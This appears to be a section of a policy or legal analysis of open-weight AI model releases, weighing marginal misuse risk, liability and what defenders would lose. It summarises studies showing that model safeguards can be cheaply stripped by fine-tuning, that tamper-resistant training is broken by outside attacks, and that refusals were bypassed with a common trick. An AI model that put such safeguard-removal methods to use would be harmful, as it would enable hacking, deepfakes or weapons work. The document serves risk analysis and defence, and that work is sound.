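Open release reduces the problem because outsiders can look for risks whether or not the developer wants them to. If liability led developers to close their models, it would remove this outside check and also give developers a reason to look less closely themselves.

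## Misuse risk: what open release adds and what closing it would prevent

Closing models would mean losing outside research, and it would prevent fewer crimes than people commit with open models. A criminal who cannot download the newest model may use an older one, buy access to a closed one or manage without AI. A better measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what wrongdoers could already do with other tools.

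Suppose 100 people would use a new open model to break into company networks. Without it, 50 would use an older open model, 30 would buy illicit access to a closed model and 20 would give up. The release adds 20 break-ins, plus any extra damage the new model lets the other 80 do.

### Why the answer depends on the harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst should:

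- Name the threat, including who the wrongdoers are and what resources they have.
- Describe how much of the harm already happens without open models.
- Describe the existing defences.
- Show what open models add, given that harm and those defences.
- Ask how easily new or better defences could deal with the addition.
- State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out steps for assessing how much misuse risk open models add beyond existing technology. It applies them to seven published studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. Those six studies do not establish whether open models add risk.

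The break-in in the running example began with a search for weak points. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of this kind. For years, attackers had used automated tools to find software flaws, and defenders could run the same tools first and repair what they found. Closing the models would not have helped much, because companies often have good reasons to search for flaws and a provider cannot easily tell which customers mean harm. The user also wrote attack code, which Kapoor and colleagues regarded as a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

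They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual deepfakes. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and by 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular woman and publish the result, which others can then use with little skill. Some of these models run on a phone. A company can repair a flaw in its network before an attacker finds it, but a woman depicted this way has no comparable way to protect herself.

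The low estimate for hacking rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are now in doubt. By September 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attack tools on its own. That month, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

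### How long safeguards last

A developer's safeguards reduce marginal risk only if they remain effective after the weights are published. In 2023, researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for under $200, showing how weak the ordinary safeguards of that generation were. Later experiments have tested newer models and safeguards designed to resist removal.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. The models' knowledge hardly changed, because the safeguards had only suppressed the answers. On a test of biology relevant to weapons, the smallest Llama model scored about 55 per cent and the largest about 85 per cent, so removing the safeguards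 exposed more knowledge in the larger models. A developer that tests only the original version will miss this difference. However, the study estimated danger by combining compliance with scores on harmless questions, which may overstate how much a model could help an attacker.

Researchers have since tried to train models whose safeguards users cannot easily undo. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such defences. In every case at least one attack made the model comply with harmful requests while leaving most of its abilities intact.

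Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release. One defence held up well on one model, and some altered models lost much of their general ability, but in most runs the defence only delayed the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues explain that the developer must choose a defence before publication, whereas the attacker can see the finished model and decide how much effort to spend. Casper and colleagues also found that defences often fail much sooner in outsiders' tests than their inventors report.

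Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better than adding safeguards after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text that could be useful for weapons and trained models on the rest. Those models did as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data, and resisted more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added later. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

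The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, however, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues say that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability without weakening defensive skills. Filtering may therefore be a reasonable precaution against biological weapons but offer little protection against the break-in.

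The newest results are encouraging but come from small models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and also actively suppressed it during training. In a model with 1 billion weights, regaining that knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone. The largest open models have a trillion weights or more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made protein models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

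### OpenAI's tests before its 2025 release

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

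Overall, these versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. On some biology tests they did slightly better than the best open models from other companies. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further biology tests with OpenAI, found the altered model about equal to o3 on average and three to five points ahead of a version of DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training, so the comparison with them probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

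OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in the model's training, but this mild filtering apparently achieved little, since the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the high-risk level. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether the model it wanted to publish was safe enough.

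Comparing a model with those already available can also miss cumulative risk. If each open model is only slightly better than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while criminals' abilities grow quickly over several releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison. It reserves the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

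### Which findings would help a court

Evidence about testing could matter most to a court deciding whether an open developer took reasonable care. Several teams have shown that tests of the original model miss much of the danger, and anyone can use the published toolkits. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. A developer could point out that hardly anyone else ran these tests, but it would still have to explain why it skipped a known and affordable check.

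Outsiders have repeatedly broken tamper-resistant training, so a court would be unlikely to find a developer careless for omitting it. The same evidence would weaken the position of a developer that relied on such training to justify publishing a dangerous model.

The filtering results are harder to apply because O'Brien and colleagues worked with models of about 7 billion weights, and OpenAI got disappointing results with a much larger one. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI filtered too little, and OpenAI could answer that nobody had shown stricter filtering to work at that size. A court also should not judge a 2024 release by experiments published a year later.

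Comparisons with existing tools bear on causation as well as care, since a victim has to show that this particular release made a difference.

### What criminals use

Hackers use both open and closed models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without permission.

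The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the agency saw no new kinds of weakness and said the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The lower cost is still evidence of some marginal risk, because it is likely to lead to more attacks. But without figures for each source of access, nobody can tell how many attackers would stop if open models disappeared and how many would turn to the resellers.

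In July 2026, experts interviewed for Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which required more technical skill and computing power. Underground markets were also selling versions of leading models that no longer refused harmful requests. In a more serious case, CBS News reported in October that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. A closed provider can find and ban such users, though a ban achieves less if a reseller can supply another account.

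Open models play a larger part in the making of sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed services can fail too, as when X users got xAI's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women around the start of 2026. But xAI could then restrict the service for all users at once, which the developer of a downloaded image model cannot do.

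Government tests of Chinese open models point to weak safeguards and fast-growing hacking ability. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The UK's AI Security Institute later warned that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

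Open-weight models have quickly narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. An independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Less than eight months later, GLM-5.3 could find and exploit flaws well enough to build working attack tools.

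Evidence on biological weapons is less direct, since researchers cannot ethically test whether AI helps people make them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outscored PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, but those scores do not measure whether models help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory, in which access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

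The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is also somewhat reassuring about the open models of that time, which remain available. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, because so few people in either group completed the tasks. It does not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do, or how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

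### What liability could prevent

Liability cannot remove weights already in circulation, and American courts have little power over foreign developers that only give models away. It could still reduce misuse if it led developers to delay releases and improve safeguards before publication, and led hosts to remove specialised versions.

Delay helps most when defenders can use the extra time. Defenders in Project Glasswing, for example, could look for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 had similar attack abilities. Every extra month gives software companies time to repair more flaws. Delaying a better deepfake model would only postpone the harm, because potential victims have nothing to repair in the meantime.

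American liability would delay releases by American developers. The delay could matter a great deal if the American model would be the strongest open model in the world, but it would prevent almost nothing if a Chinese company had already published an equally capable one.

Liability could also lead developers to test altered versions of their models and filter their training data. Better tests would prevent more harm than better refusals, because a developer that finds a serious danger can still decide not to publish the model.

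Removing specialised versions of image models offers the best chance of reducing deepfakes. Kapoor and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible and justified to crack down on models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. The user in the example may well depend on an add-on that someone else made, and laws on tools made mainly for wrongful use already give hosts a reason to delete it.

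However, Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face store so many models that they struggle to reliably identify the ones that break their rules. Uploaders can also move to smaller sites or private groups. A host that acts on reports from victims and researchers would miss some files but would not have to test every upload. These removals would hardly affect the skilled hacker who broke into the company's network, because he can adapt a general model himself.

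### What defenders would lose

Closing models would also take tools away from people who defend against crime. A hospital can search its network for weaknesses by running an open model on its own computers. With a closed model, it might have to send an outside company a detailed description of those weaknesses, and possibly patient records. The company might also refuse the request, because a hospital testing its defences can look much like a criminal planning an attack.

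Defenders already benefit from AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Linux developers had repaired more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month. But a repair protects an organisation only once the organisation installs it, and attackers can exploit the flaw until then. The hospital therefore gains less from an open model if it lacks the staff to act on what the model finds.

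Programmes that give vetted defenders access to closed models could replace some of what open models offer. They suit large companies and operators of critical infrastructure better than a small clinic abroad, which may never pass the vetting. A provider can also end a programme or change its terms, whereas a defender who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

Relying on a few closed providers creates another danger. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which put a large share of the world's computers at risk because so many used similar processors. If most hospitals, banks and software companies depended on the same two or three models, one undiscovered fault could affect them all. An outage or a successful attack on a provider could also cut off service to many of them at once.

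Open models reduce that dependence because organisations can adapt them in different ways and run them independently, but they do not remove it, since many adapted versions share the faults of the same original model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that criminals may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open model is a useful backup for a hospital only if the hospital has installed and tested it before its usual provider fails.
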